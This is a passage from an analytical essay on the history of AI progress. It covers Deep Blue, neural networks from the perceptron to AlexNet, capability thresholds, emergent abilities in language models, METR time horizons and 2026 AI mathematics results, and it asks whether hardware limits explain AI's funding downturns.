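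That speed came from 480 specialised chips working together. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports that each chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Together they could have examined about a billion, but the difficulty of coordinating them reduced that by roughly four-fifths. Hsu, Deep Blue's chief designer, calls speed "secondary" in the chip's design, and believed a faster redesign running in a desktop computer might beat the champion.

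The date also depended on how much IBM was willing to spend. Thompson and colleagues find that the cost of chess systems peaked with the Kasparov matches and then fell. BYTE's *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov* (1997) reports that a leading program for personal computers examined only 15,000 to 20,000 positions a second, less than a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed. But Rebel 6 had a rating of 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. With a gain of 50 points a year, ordinary computers would have needed about nine more years to reach Kasparov's level. IBM's money probably made the event happen somewhat earlier and more dramatically.

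### Why other tasks were harder

Chess suited this approach unusually well. The rules are exact, both players can see the whole position, and every game has a clear result. A program doesn't have to find the pieces in a camera image, and counting them is a fairly good way to judge who is winning. Programmers could test whether a change had helped by having the program play more games. A robot or a translation program had few of these advantages.

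Deep Blue's hardware was no use for other AI tasks either. Moravec estimates that it had only about 1,000 MIPS of general-purpose computing. The rest of its power was in chips that could only play chess.

The same method worked poorly even in Go, which also has exact rules and a clear winner. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. At the start of a Go game, each extra ply would multiply the work by 19 even with perfect pruning. A thousandfold speed-up would therefore add about 2.3 plies, compared with 3.9 in chess. Judging who is ahead in an unfinished game is also much harder in Go.

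Go programs date from about 1970 but were still weak when Deep Blue won in 1997. That year an astrophysicist told the New York Times that computers might need a hundred years to beat the best Go players. They did it in nineteen years, and their success depended on new methods. In 2006 programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing many games from that point to the end, partly at random, and checking how often the move leads to a win. AlphaGo combined this search with neural networks and beat the leading player Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016.

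Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo also used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, a factor of about 100 from better chips and 75 from using more of them. In a plain alpha-beta search of Go, that extra computing power would have added only about three plies. Computing power explains 49% of the variation in the strength of Go programs since 1990, compared with 88% for chess since 1957.

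## Neural networks from the perceptron to 2012

AlphaGo's neural networks came from a line of research that most of the field gave up around 1970. Interest returned in the 1980s, faded in the 1990s and became overwhelming after 2012. People often cite neural networks as the clearest case of a good method that had to wait for faster computers, which is fair for the last twenty years of the wait. For roughly the first fifteen years, hardly anybody knew how to train a network with more than one layer on any computer.

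### What one layer cannot do

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a mathematical model of a nerve cell, in 1957. *A brief history of deep learning*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Waterloo, describes its inputs as binary, with an extra "bias" input that always equals 1. The perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Whenever it gets an example wrong, a simple rule adjusts the weights to move the total in the right direction.

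Exclusive-or is a function of two inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. To compute it, a perceptron with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and a bias weight *b* would have to meet four conditions:

1. With both inputs off, *b* ≤ 0.
2. With only the first on, *w*₁ + *b* > 0.
3. With only the second on, *w*₂ + *b* > 0.
4. With both on, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0.

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0. Since *b* is zero or negative, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* is at least as large as this sum, so it is also positive, which violates the fourth condition. So no set of weights meets all four conditions, and a faster computer could not find one.

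Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT analysed limits of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Alspector and Dietterich think the book was partly responsible for a "neural net winter", in which American government money for neural networks dried up for about 15 years. Minsky and Papert also objected, according to a timeline in Indiana University's *History of deep learning (and some videos)*, that computers lacked the processing power for large networks, but more power would not have answered their first objection.

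A network with a second layer can compute exclusive-or. Suppose one unit turns on when at least one input is on, and another turns on only when both are. A third unit that turns on when the first is on and the second is off computes exclusive-or. Researchers had known since 1943 that networks of such units could compute any logical function, but they had no good rule for learning the middle units' weights. A programmer could set those weights by hand, but had to work out what each middle unit should compute. Hinton (1989) described the older learning procedures as limited to simple associations between representations specified from outside.

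### What backpropagation added

The units in the middle, called hidden units, have no correct answer to learn from. If the network gets an example wrong, the training data doesn't show which hidden unit was at fault. Backpropagation solves this by calculating how much each weight contributed to the error:

1. The network processes an example, and the program compares the output with the right answer.
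2. For each output unit, the program calculates how much a small change in that unit's total would change the error. Call this value δ.
3. It works backwards to the hidden units. For hidden unit *j*, δ*ⱼ* = *f*′(*sⱼ*) × Σ *wⱼₖ*δ*ₖ*, where the sum covers every unit *k* that *j* feeds, *wⱼₖ* is the connecting weight, and *f*′(*sⱼ*) is how steeply *j*'s output responds to its total.
4. It changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then moves to the next example.

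The third step requires units whose output rises smoothly. A perceptron's output jumps from 0 to 1, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect on the output and doesn't indicate which way to adjust the weight.

Backpropagation also reduces the computation needed to train a network. A cruder method is to change one weight, rerun the network to see whether the error falls, and repeat this for every weight. For a network with 9,760 weights, that takes 9,760 runs per example. Backpropagation gets the same information with roughly as much computation as three runs. This is a saving of more than 3,000-fold, equivalent to about 23 years of hardware progress if speed doubles every two years.

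David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the best-known account of backpropagation in 1986. Their paper made the idea popular, though Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* points out that others had it earlier. The Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa had worked out the underlying calculation by 1970 but did not apply it to neural networks. The mathematics therefore existed before the first downturn began, but the people who could have used it did not know about it.

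### A network that read postcodes

Yann LeCun spent a year with Hinton in Toronto and moved to Bell Laboratories in 1988. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) presented a network that read digits from real American envelopes. The network learned from 7,291 images, each 16 by 16 pixels.

The network was convolutional. Each unit in its first layer took input from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and units in the same group shared one set of weights, so the group detected the same feature, such as a short stroke, anywhere in the image. Because of this sharing, the network had only 9,760 separate weights for its about 65,000 connections, which made it less likely to memorise its small set of examples.

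Training took 23 passes through the images and three days on a Sun-4/260, the workstation that beat Symbolics's Lisp machines in the 1987 speed tests. The network then misread 5% of 2,007 new digits. Two people who tried the same test misread an average of 2.5%.

*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) described an improved version with only 2,578 separate weights. It added layers that averaged neighbouring units, which the group had left out of the first network because they took too much computing. Training again took about three days, on a newer Sun. About half of the network's mistakes came from faulty separation of the digits, which Postal Service contractors had done beforehand, and another quarter came from wrong labels in the data.

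Running a trained network took little computation. A signal-processing chip in a personal computer could read 10 to 12 digits a second from a video camera, and it spent more of that time preparing the images than running the network. By the mid-1990s, banks were using LeCun's technology to process cheques, and at one point it read more than a tenth of those deposited in the United States. Neural networks therefore had a profitable use on ordinary hardware around the end of the second downturn.

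### The same network in 2022

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a former head of computer vision at Tesla, rebuilt the first of these networks. The original images had probably disappeared, so he took digits from a later, larger collection and shrank them to the same size. Training took about 90 seconds on a fanless laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster than in 1989. If speed had doubled every two years for those 33 years, training would have been 90,000 times faster. But Karpathy's program handled one image at a time and did not use the laptop's graphics processor, and he thought training could be made another 100 times faster.

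He then applied techniques that researchers had developed or popularised since 1989:

| Version | Training images | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 1989 | 7,291 | 102 |
| Karpathy's copy | 7,291 | 82 |
| Modern error measure and training procedure | 7,291 | 72 |
| The same, with training images shifted by up to a pixel | 7,291 | 43 |
| The same, with dropout and simpler units | 7,291 | 32 |
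| Karpathy's copy, with more data only | 50,000 | 54 |
| All the techniques and more data | 50,000 | 24 |

Dropout randomly switches off units during training, which makes it harder for the network to memorise examples. Together, the new techniques cut mistakes by about 60% without new data or a larger network. They nearly quadrupled the training time, but LeCun's group could have run the 1989 workstation for almost 12 days instead of three.

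This counts against the strong form of the compute-starvation account, because techniques nobody had yet thought of or adopted would have removed much of the network's remaining error. But finding those techniques took many experiments, and progress is slow when an experiment lasts 12 days. Karpathy also ran out of improvements. Many later inventions help only in much larger networks, and he concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have been stuck without a bigger computer.

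### ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues began assembling in 2007. In an annual contest that started in 2010, programs sorted the photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. In 2010 and 2011 every team got at least 25% wrong. Teams usually wrote rules for extracting useful features from an image, then trained a simpler program on those features.

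In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered AlexNet, which had an error rate of 16.4% when trained only on the contest's images. Their best entry averaged seven networks, two of them trained with extra photographs, and lowered the error rate to 15.3%. The runner-up's error rate was about 26%.

AlexNet was a convolutional network much like LeCun's, with eight layers of weights instead of four and 60 million weights instead of 9,760. It was too big for the memory of one graphics processing unit (GPU), so Krizhevsky split it between two GTX 580s, which Nvidia made for video games and sold for about $500 each. Training took five to six days for 90 passes through 1.2 million images.

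The computing can be worked out from these figures. Learning from an example takes about three times as much arithmetic as classifying it:

- **1989 network:** 128,000 operations to classify an image × 3 × 168,000 presentations = about 64 billion operations.
- **AlexNet:** 1.43 billion × 3 × 1.2 million images × 90 passes = about 460,000 trillion operations.

AlexNet used about 7 million times as much computing as LeCun's group had. If ordinary processors had doubled in speed every 18 months for 23 years, they would have accounted for a factor of about 40,000. A similar network of 2011 had run 60 times faster on a GPU than on an ordinary processor, and Krizhevsky used two GPUs for nearly twice as long as LeCun's group had used its Sun. These factors multiply to about 9 million, which is close enough to 7 million to suggest that no large factor is missing.

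### Threshold, new chips or new data?

Neural networks' capability seems to have increased gradually with size, rather than jumping at a sharp threshold that AlexNet crossed. Removing one of AlexNet's five convolutional layers made the results worse, but the network still worked. Its designers wrote that memory and the training time they would tolerate had limited its size, and that faster GPUs and bigger datasets should improve it further.

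AlexNet's improvement in image recognition was also smaller than its reputation suggests. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found that it equalled three to six years of progress at the earlier rate, depending on how one measures error. That range is uncertain because the earlier rate comes from only two contests.

Neural networks had already begun to succeed elsewhere. Dan Cireşan's group in Switzerland won four image competitions between May 2011 and September 2012 with convolutional networks on GPUs. Sevilla and colleagues add that the leading speech laboratories came to expect major advances from the same methods between 2009 and early 2012, and they therefore date the start of the deep learning era to about 2010. The 2012 contest showed several years of improvement in one public result, as Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov had.

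The move to GPUs was more abrupt. Drawing a video-game scene means doing the same arithmetic on many pixels at once. A neural network does much the same with its units, so a GPU's many small processors suit it too. Researchers rewrote their programs to run on these chips, which gamers had already paid to develop. In 2006 a convolutional network ran only about four times faster on a GPU than on an ordinary processor, but later gains reached 60-fold, equal to almost twelve years of ordinary hardware progress at a two-year doubling time.

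A shortage of data may explain the delay as well as a shortage of computing power does. A network with 60 million weights can simply memorise a small collection of photographs, and AlexNet's designers struggled to prevent this even with 1.2 million of them. When Hinton asked a sceptical colleague which test would convince him, the colleague first named an older image collection, which Hinton rejected as too small. ImageNet needed the web to supply photographs and thousands of online workers to label them, so nobody could have built it cheaply in 1987. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a lack of computing power would have held neural networks back even if the data had existed earlier. He is probably right, but a network trained on a GPU in 1987 would also have been held back, because it would have had very little data to learn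 from. Each extra image also adds to the training time, so the two shortages are difficult to separate. For reading digits, though, the shortage of data was easier to fix. Karpathy cut mistakes by a third just by using seven times as many images.

The evidence fits Alspector and Dietterich's explanation that large datasets, better training methods and GPUs together caused the change. GPUs probably had the most influence on its timing, because ImageNet was already available in 2010 and most of the method dated from 1989.

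### When could a laboratory have afforded it?

The table estimates how long earlier computers would have taken to train AlexNet. For the two supercomputer rows, it makes the generous assumption that one instruction does one arithmetic operation and that the program keeps the whole machine busy.

| Hardware | Year | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Sun-4/260, at the speed it trained the digit reader | 1989 | 59,000 years |
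| Connection Machine, second model | 1988 | 1.5–7 years |
| Largest experimental supercomputers | 1998 | a few days |
| 180 ordinary processors | 2005 | about a month |
| Two GTX 580s | 2012 | 5–6 days |

The 2005 row is an estimate worked backwards from 2011 hardware. At a sixtieth of a GPU's speed, one 2011 processor would have needed 120 times as long as the two GPUs, or about 660 days, so 22 processors could have done the job in a month. With speeds doubling every two years, a laboratory in 2005 would have needed about 180 processors to finish in the same time. A cluster of that size probably cost a few hundred thousand dollars, less than the price of a new PDP-10 in its day.

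Processors lose time when they have to exchange results, as Deep Blue's chips did. If a cluster lost four-fifths of its speed this way, the date would move to about 2010. By then, a single graphics card was a much cheaper option. Researchers at Stanford had used one in 2009 to train a different kind of network with 100 million weights.

Comparable computing therefore became affordable to a well-funded laboratory sometime between 2005 and 2010. Researchers might have got AlexNet's result a few years early if they had had the images and had believed it was worth trying. They could not have got it in the 1980s, because one training run would have taken at least a year and a half even on the fastest machine DARPA paid for, and Krizhevsky spent much of 2012 retraining the network with different settings.

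Easier tasks needed much less computing power. The Sun-4/260 ran at about 10 MIPS, so a PDP-10 at 1 MIPS would have needed about a month to train the 1989 digit reader. The images would have had to stay on disk because they exceeded the memory a program could address. A month on a shared half-million-dollar computer was a lot for one experiment, and LeCun's group needed many, but a single run was possible in 1974. The lack of a training method and a collection of digits held back the digit reader at least as much as the lack of a computer.

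### What this means for the two downturns

DARPA's main AI programmes could not have turned faster machines into better neural networks, because they mostly funded other work. In the 1970s they supported planning, robots and speech, and in the 1980s Strategic Computing concentrated on expert systems. Alspector and Dietterich call Strategic Computing "rule-based" in their history of machine learning at DARPA. Carnegie Mellon's driving network was an unplanned exception within the programme.

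Slow computers may have steered some researchers away from neural networks. Liu's *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* quotes Peter Norvig, who was a graduate student at Berkeley when Hinton visited in about 1981. After the visit, Norvig and his fellow students built a neural network from scratch. It learned exclusive-or and then something slightly harder. On their first real problem, it ran overnight and through the next day without settling on an answer, so they returned to knowledge-based systems. Norvig thinks a modern computer would probably have finished in five seconds.

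This account is the best argument that a lack of computing power held back neural networks, because it suggests that the shortage could steer people away from the method that needed more of it. But it is a single forty-year-old memory of an experiment done five years before backpropagation became popular. The students may have been using a weaker learning procedure, or their program may have had a bug. A faster computer would at least have let them find out the same afternoon whether either was true.

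The unpopularity of neural networks in the 1990s is harder to explain by method alone. Backpropagation was well known, computers were improving quickly and LeCun's networks were reading cheques, yet most machine-learning researchers preferred other statistical methods. These matched neural networks on the problems of the time and had better mathematical foundations. Neural networks would later benefit most from larger datasets and larger models, but researchers had little reason to choose them while both were small. In 1995, researchers could not have found out how large that benefit would be on any computer they could afford.

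If DARPA had put all its AI money into neural networks in 1983, it might have had digit readers and road-following programs a few years sooner. But by 1993 it still would not have had a machine that could recognise ordinary objects, which was closer to what it had promised Congress.

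## Capability thresholds and abrupt progress

Dictation, desert driving and object recognition all seemed stuck for decades and then began to work within a few years, while computing power grew fairly steadily. Capability thresholds could explain this. If a method is useless for a task below some amount of computing power and works above it, steady growth in computing power will produce a long wait followed by sudden success. Thresholds can arise in several ways, and faster computers help much more with some kinds than with others.

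### A minimum amount of computing

Suppose a task needs a computer of speed *C*\*, researchers start with speed *C*₀, and speed doubles every *d* years. They reach the threshold after *d* × log₂(*C*\*/*C*₀) years. With a thousandfold gap and a two-year doubling time, that takes twenty years. After ten years, their computers are 32 times as fast as at the start but have only 3% of the speed they need. If the method is useless below the threshold, it still produces no useful results after a decade of exponential growth.

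An estimate of *C*\* that is ten times too low makes the predicted date 6.6 years too early, regardless of the size of the gap. If better programs halve the requirement every two years while hardware speed doubles over the same period, the twenty-year wait falls to ten years.

Some thresholds are firmer than others. A self-driving car has to react to the road in real time, so its computer needs a minimum speed. Proving a theorem or training a neural network takes a certain amount of computation, so the speed required depends on how long people will wait. A group willing to run a program for a year instead of a week can use a machine 52 times slower, and could start about 11 years earlier, provided the machine has enough memory.

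### Tasks with many steps

Many tasks fail if any one step fails. If a program gets each of *n* steps right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability *p*^*n*. For ten steps, the chance of success is 0.1% at *p* = 0.5, 35% at 0.9 and 90% at 0.99. In this table, each row halves the error rate of the row above:

| Errors per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
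|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 25% | 6% | almost 0 |
| 12.5% | 26% | almost 0 |
| 6.3% | 52% | 0.2% |
| 3.1% | 73% | 4% |
| 1.6% | 85% | 21% |
| 0.8% | 92% | 46% |

The error rate falls at the same pace throughout, but someone who checks only whether the 100-step task succeeds sees no progress in the first three rows. A task with ten times as many steps needs an error rate about ten times lower, which takes just over three more halvings.

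Early dictation software shows how much a gain in word accuracy can matter to a user. By one account, the first version of NaturallySpeaking got about 75% of words right. If its errors were independent, only 6% of its ten-word sentences would have been free of mistakes, compared with 60% at 95% accuracy.

Real errors are rarely independent, and a program that can detect them needs far fewer attempts. If each step succeeds with probability *p* = 0.5, a program that can't detect its errors needs about 1,000 attempts at a ten-step task to complete it once. A program that can check each step and repeat the failures needs about 20 attempts at single steps. Hardware progress would take more than ten years to provide the same saving.

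Being able to check the final answer also helps, because a program can then use extra computing to make more attempts and keep one that works. A program that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, but the extra computing is wasted if nobody can recognise the successful attempt.

### Price ceilings

A program can work for years before anyone outside a laboratory can afford it. If it needs a computer costing *P*₀ and buyers will pay at most *P*\*, sales begin after *d* × log₂(*P*₀/*P*\*) years, where *d* is now the time it takes for the price of a given amount of computing to halve. If a program needed a half-million-dollar PDP-10 and prices halved every two years, it would take 16 years for a computer of the same power to cost $2,000. In such cases, people start using the program suddenly even though the technology improves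 gradually.

Falling prices can also destroy a market, as they did for Lisp machines once cheaper workstations were good enough for most customers.

### Several missing ingredients

A task that needs a method, data and computing cannot succeed until the last of these becomes available. Getting either of the others sooner makes no difference. For AlexNet, the main method was well known from 1986, comparable computing became affordable between 2005 and 2010, and the ImageNet contest started in 2010. A free supercomputer in 1995 would not have produced AlexNet without ImageNet's photographs. If the order of arrival is unknown, the chance that computing comes last is one in three.

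Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, give a more formal version of this idea. They describe three kinds of constraint on a family of AI methods:

- **Representation:** the method cannot express the answer, as a single-layer perceptron cannot express exclusive-or.
- **Computation:** finding the answer takes an impractical amount of work, as in a search that grows exponentially with depth.
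- **Statistics:** there is too little data to guarantee that the method will do well on new examples.

In this account, a method is in a "winter regime" when at least two of these constraints limit it at the same time, given realistic amounts of data and computing.

Training deep networks poses a problem with the same mathematics as a task with many steps. Backpropagation passes a correction backwards through the network, and each layer can weaken it. If each layer passes on at most a fraction *c* of the correction, the first of *L* layers receives at most *c*^(*L*−1) of it. With *c* = ½, that is 1/128 for eight layers and about 1/500,000 for twenty. Researchers overcame this mainly by changing the units, the starting weights and the connections between layers. Waiting for faster processors would have been a poor solution, because the correction shrinks exponentially with the number of layers.

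Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar "do not claim that particular theorems mechanically caused the winters," and they name economics, hardware, programming practice and the sociology of research as other influences. They consider mathematical fragility necessary but not sufficient for the kind of collapse that AI's leading methods suffered. They present their main proposition as a way to organise known results, not as a new theorem.

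One problem with their criterion is that it relies heavily on worst-case guarantees. By the standard statistical bound they use, a network with 10,000 weights needs about 32 million labelled examples to guarantee that its error rate on new data is within five percentage points of its error rate in training. LeCun's network had 9,760 weights, learned from 7,291 images and misread only 5% of new digits. By the same calculation, AlexNet would have needed about 190 billion photographs, 160,000 times as many as it had. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar acknowledge that the bound is uninformative for datasets of a size that was practical in the 1980s.

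The computational constraint is similar. They cite a 1992 proof that training even a network of three simple threshold units is NP-complete, though they note that this is a worst-case result. If worst-case hardness and missing guarantees are enough to put a method in a winter regime, AlexNet arguably belonged to one in 2012, just as the largest boom in AI's history was starting. The list of constraints helps identify what a project lacked, but it doesn't reliably separate methods that were about to fail from those about to succeed.

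### Why average progress can still be smooth

A whole field can progress steadily even if each task in it goes directly from impossible to possible at some threshold of computing power. Suppose that 100 tasks have thresholds spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 1 MIPS and 1 million MIPS. Twenty doublings cover that range, so each doubling makes five more tasks possible. If computing power doubles every two years, the field solves two or three tasks a year for forty years.

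If the thresholds are clustered, progress speeds up when computers reach the cluster. For example, if half the thresholds lie between 100 and 1,000 MIPS and the rest are spread evenly over the remaining range, the field solves 20 tasks in the first 13 years and 50 in the next seven.

Capability thresholds in chess look evenly spread. Each human player's skill is a kind of threshold, and programs passed these steadily for forty years, though newspapers paid most attention to Kasparov. The vision tasks on Moravec's list are also spread out, from following a white line at 1 MIPS to mapping a room at 1,000 MIPS.

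Progress therefore looks more abrupt to someone watching fewer tasks. In the evenly spread example, a funder who backs one task for five years has a one-in-eight chance of success, while one who backs six unrelated tasks over the same period has a 55% chance of at least one success. DARPA staked Strategic Computing's reputation on three military demonstrations, which made disappointment more likely even if its planners were right about the field as a whole.

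### Sudden gains in language models

Researchers have recently argued about a similar question in large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. Jason Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities appeared suddenly as models grew. They called an ability emergent if large models have it and small ones lack it, a definition quoted in *Emergence* (2025). In their typical case, models given a few examples of a task perform no better than chance below a certain size and much better above it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning, translation and specialised coding among the emergent abilities.

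Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of measure created many of these jumps. If a model gets each word right with independent probability *p*, and a ten-word answer counts only when every word is right, its expected score is *p*^10, which stays near zero while *p* improves from 0.3 to 0.6. Measures that gave partial credit showed mostly smooth gains. Schaeffer's group allowed that some jumps could still be real, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

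A test with a pass mark can make steady progress look abrupt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) models this with a hidden score *z* = *a* log *s* + *b*, where *s* is the size of the model, and a test that reports only whether *z* exceeds a mark τ. Suppose the score starts at 20, rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in size, and needs to exceed 60. The model has to grow more than 10,000-fold before it passes, although its score rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase. Computer chess ratings follow nearly this formula, rising about 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing, with a match against the world champion as the pass mark.

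Later studies suggest that changing the measure removes some jumps but not all. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes work by Du and colleagues, who compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. They found that certain abilities appeared only once prediction errors fell to a particular level, and that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point." *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, though results from small models may not apply to large ones.

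*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes another explanation. Some researchers attribute the supposed new abilities to larger models being better at learning from examples in the prompt and at following instructions. Both skills improve fairly predictably. If this is right, a model may seem to acquire twenty abilities at once because it has improved at one or two skills that all twenty tests require.

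For a model's users, a jump in the pass rate is real whatever causes it. The choice of measure matters more to funders deciding whether to keep paying. A funder who sees a hidden score rise from 20 to 50 has more reason to continue than one who sees only four failed tests in a row. Chess programs had such a score in their ratings, but the robotics projects that lost their funding in the 1970s had nothing comparable.

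### Steady time horizons and a run of mathematical proofs

AI progress in 2026 includes both patterns. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons doubled every four months in METR's original chart. METR updated the chart in November 2026 with much longer tasks and still found exponential growth in some capabilities.

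The doubling time in METR's time horizon trend is fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and one plausible kind of error could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

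AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete measured by how long they take people, has grown only roughly steadily. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the growth from 2019 to 2025 at a little under two doublings a year. In early 2026 the longest horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12 between two models released two and a half months apart, though the 12-hour figure is very uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

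In mathematics, by contrast, major results came within weeks of each other. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson called that day one of the biggest in mathematical history. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers.

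Steady improvement could produce a rush like this because open problems are the ones mathematicians have not been able to solve. A system below their level therefore solves none of them, however quickly it is improving, until it surpasses the mathematicians. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes the earlier stages, which attracted less attention. A few years ago people were mocking leading models for failing to multiply numbers consistently, and in mid-2025 two systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* still described one mathematician's collection of problems as the source of AI's greatest successes in mathematics.

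OpenAI's figures also look like those of a system passing through a range of thresholds. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and that 63% of the 372 results are full solutions. The model therefore completely solved about 6% of the list, so most of the problems' thresholds were still above its ability. Part of the suddenness came from the timing of publication, since the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is dated September 23, almost two weeks before the release.

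First Proof (2026), which tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, recorded smaller gains. In October, two leading systems solved nine and seven of ten problems, each two more than in the previous round. A system built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, solved none. Reviewers found it generally less capable than the best model of December 2025, so a lag of more than ten months separated a score of zero from scores of seven and nine.

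The *p*^*n* model links time horizons to single tasks. If errors are equally likely at every point in a task, a model with horizon *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability 2^(−*t*/*h*). With a horizon of 12 hours, its chance of finishing a 120-hour project is 2^(−10), or about 0.1%. If the horizon doubles every four months, that chance reaches 50% in just over a year and 90% in two years. METR fits a different curve to its data, but with any similar curve, a project can go from almost hopeless to routine in about two years while the average horizon grows at a constant rate.

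Mathematics also had the advantage that computers can check proofs, so developers can train models on successful attempts and discard failed ones. Models are lagging on tasks without such a check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI tests and its staff found none of the tests useful.

Thresholds probably explain much of the contrast between the two trends, but some of the rapid progress in mathematics may be a real acceleration. Time horizons also seem to be growing faster than their long-run trend, which a pass mark cannot explain.

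### The six cases

The table applies these models to the six historical cases. Most of the computing figures are rough estimates.

| Case | Computing needed | What researchers had | First success | Best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and general problem solving, 1970s | 1,000 MIPS for the first stage of seeing; no fixed amount for search | about 1 MIPS | rough 3D maps of rooms around 2000, at about 1,000 MIPS | minimum computing for vision; none for search |
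| Speech | 28 MIPS for Harpy; 1,200–3,600 MIPS for IBM's program | 1–3 MIPS | dictation in 1997, at just over 100 MIPS | minimum computing and a price ceiling |
| Expert systems and Lisp machines | little for XCON | about 1 MIPS | early 1980s, on the machines of the day | price ceiling for Lisp machines; missing knowledge for expert systems |
| State programmes | 10–100 BIPS for the vehicle's vision, by DARPA's estimate | up to 0.1 billion operations a second in the vehicle | motorway in 1987 on a few MIPS; desert in 2005 at 10–20 BIPS | several missing ingredients |
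| Chess | about 150 million positions a second | 700,000 a second in 1988 | 1997, at 200 million a second | smooth progress with one pass mark |
| Neural networks | 460,000 trillion operations to train AlexNet | about 10 MIPS in 1989 | 2012, on two graphics processors | several missing ingredients |

The idea that programs start working once computers reach a certain minimum power best fits robot vision and speech, though even there the programs that succeeded differed from the original ones. General problem solving by search has no such threshold, because the computing it needs keeps growing with the size of the problem. Expert systems had enough computing power from the start.

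People estimated the requirement in advance in four of the cases. The two best forecasts came from Deep Blue's designers and the Bakers, who each had a working program and could measure how far it fell short. Deep Blue's designers were also building the machine, so they had some control over whether their forecast came true.

Forecasts made without a working method did much worse. Moravec's forecast of 1986 for matching a human being was far too early. DARPA's estimate of the computing power needed for speech was ten times too high for Harpy. Its 1983 estimate for driving was about right for the desert but thousands of times too high for an empty motorway. Japan's Fifth Generation project is the clearest failure, because it reached the lower end of its speed target but did not produce the planned applications.

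The neural-network threshold and the link from IBM's hour-long sentence to the dictation software of 1997 were both calculated only after the technology had succeeded, in the first case with AlexNet. Such calculations are too easy to fit to a known date. If the gap is about 1,000-fold but could be ten times larger or smaller, and computing power doubles every one to two years, the predicted wait is anywhere from 7 to 27 years. A match with the real date is therefore only weak evidence that computing power was the last thing missing.

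### Why a threshold does not explain the cuts

When a task needs a minimum amount of computing power, steady hardware growth can produce a sudden gain in what AI can do. Later hardware growth doesn't reverse that gain, since researchers who can do a task with today's computers can still do it with next year's. A funder who responded only to what AI could do would therefore never have a reason to cut funding from one year to the next.

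Computing power also fell short of the thresholds in years when AI was well funded. Robot vision had far less than it needed in the 1960s, when American money was plentiful, and again in 1983, when DARPA started Strategic Computing. The shortage alone therefore cannot explain why funding was generous in some years and cut in others. Something else must have changed.

The Lisp machine market is the only case where crossing a threshold directly caused a decline, and the companies it hurt sold computers.

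Repeated failure could still have discouraged funders, because before a threshold is reached, a project that needs ten more years looks exactly like one that will never work. Suppose a funder thinks a method has a 50% chance of never working and a 50% chance of starting to work at some point in the next forty years, with every year equally likely. After ten years without success, the funder should put the chance that it will ever work at 43%, and after twenty years, at 33%.

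Confidence should therefore have declined slowly, which doesn't match what happened to SRI's robotics or Strategic Computing's budget in 1986. A funder who stops paying whenever the odds of success fall below some minimum could withdraw suddenly, but that minimum depends on the funder's patience, competing priorities and what researchers have promised. All of these can change within a year while computers keep improving at the usual rate.

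## Expectations, funding and hype cycles

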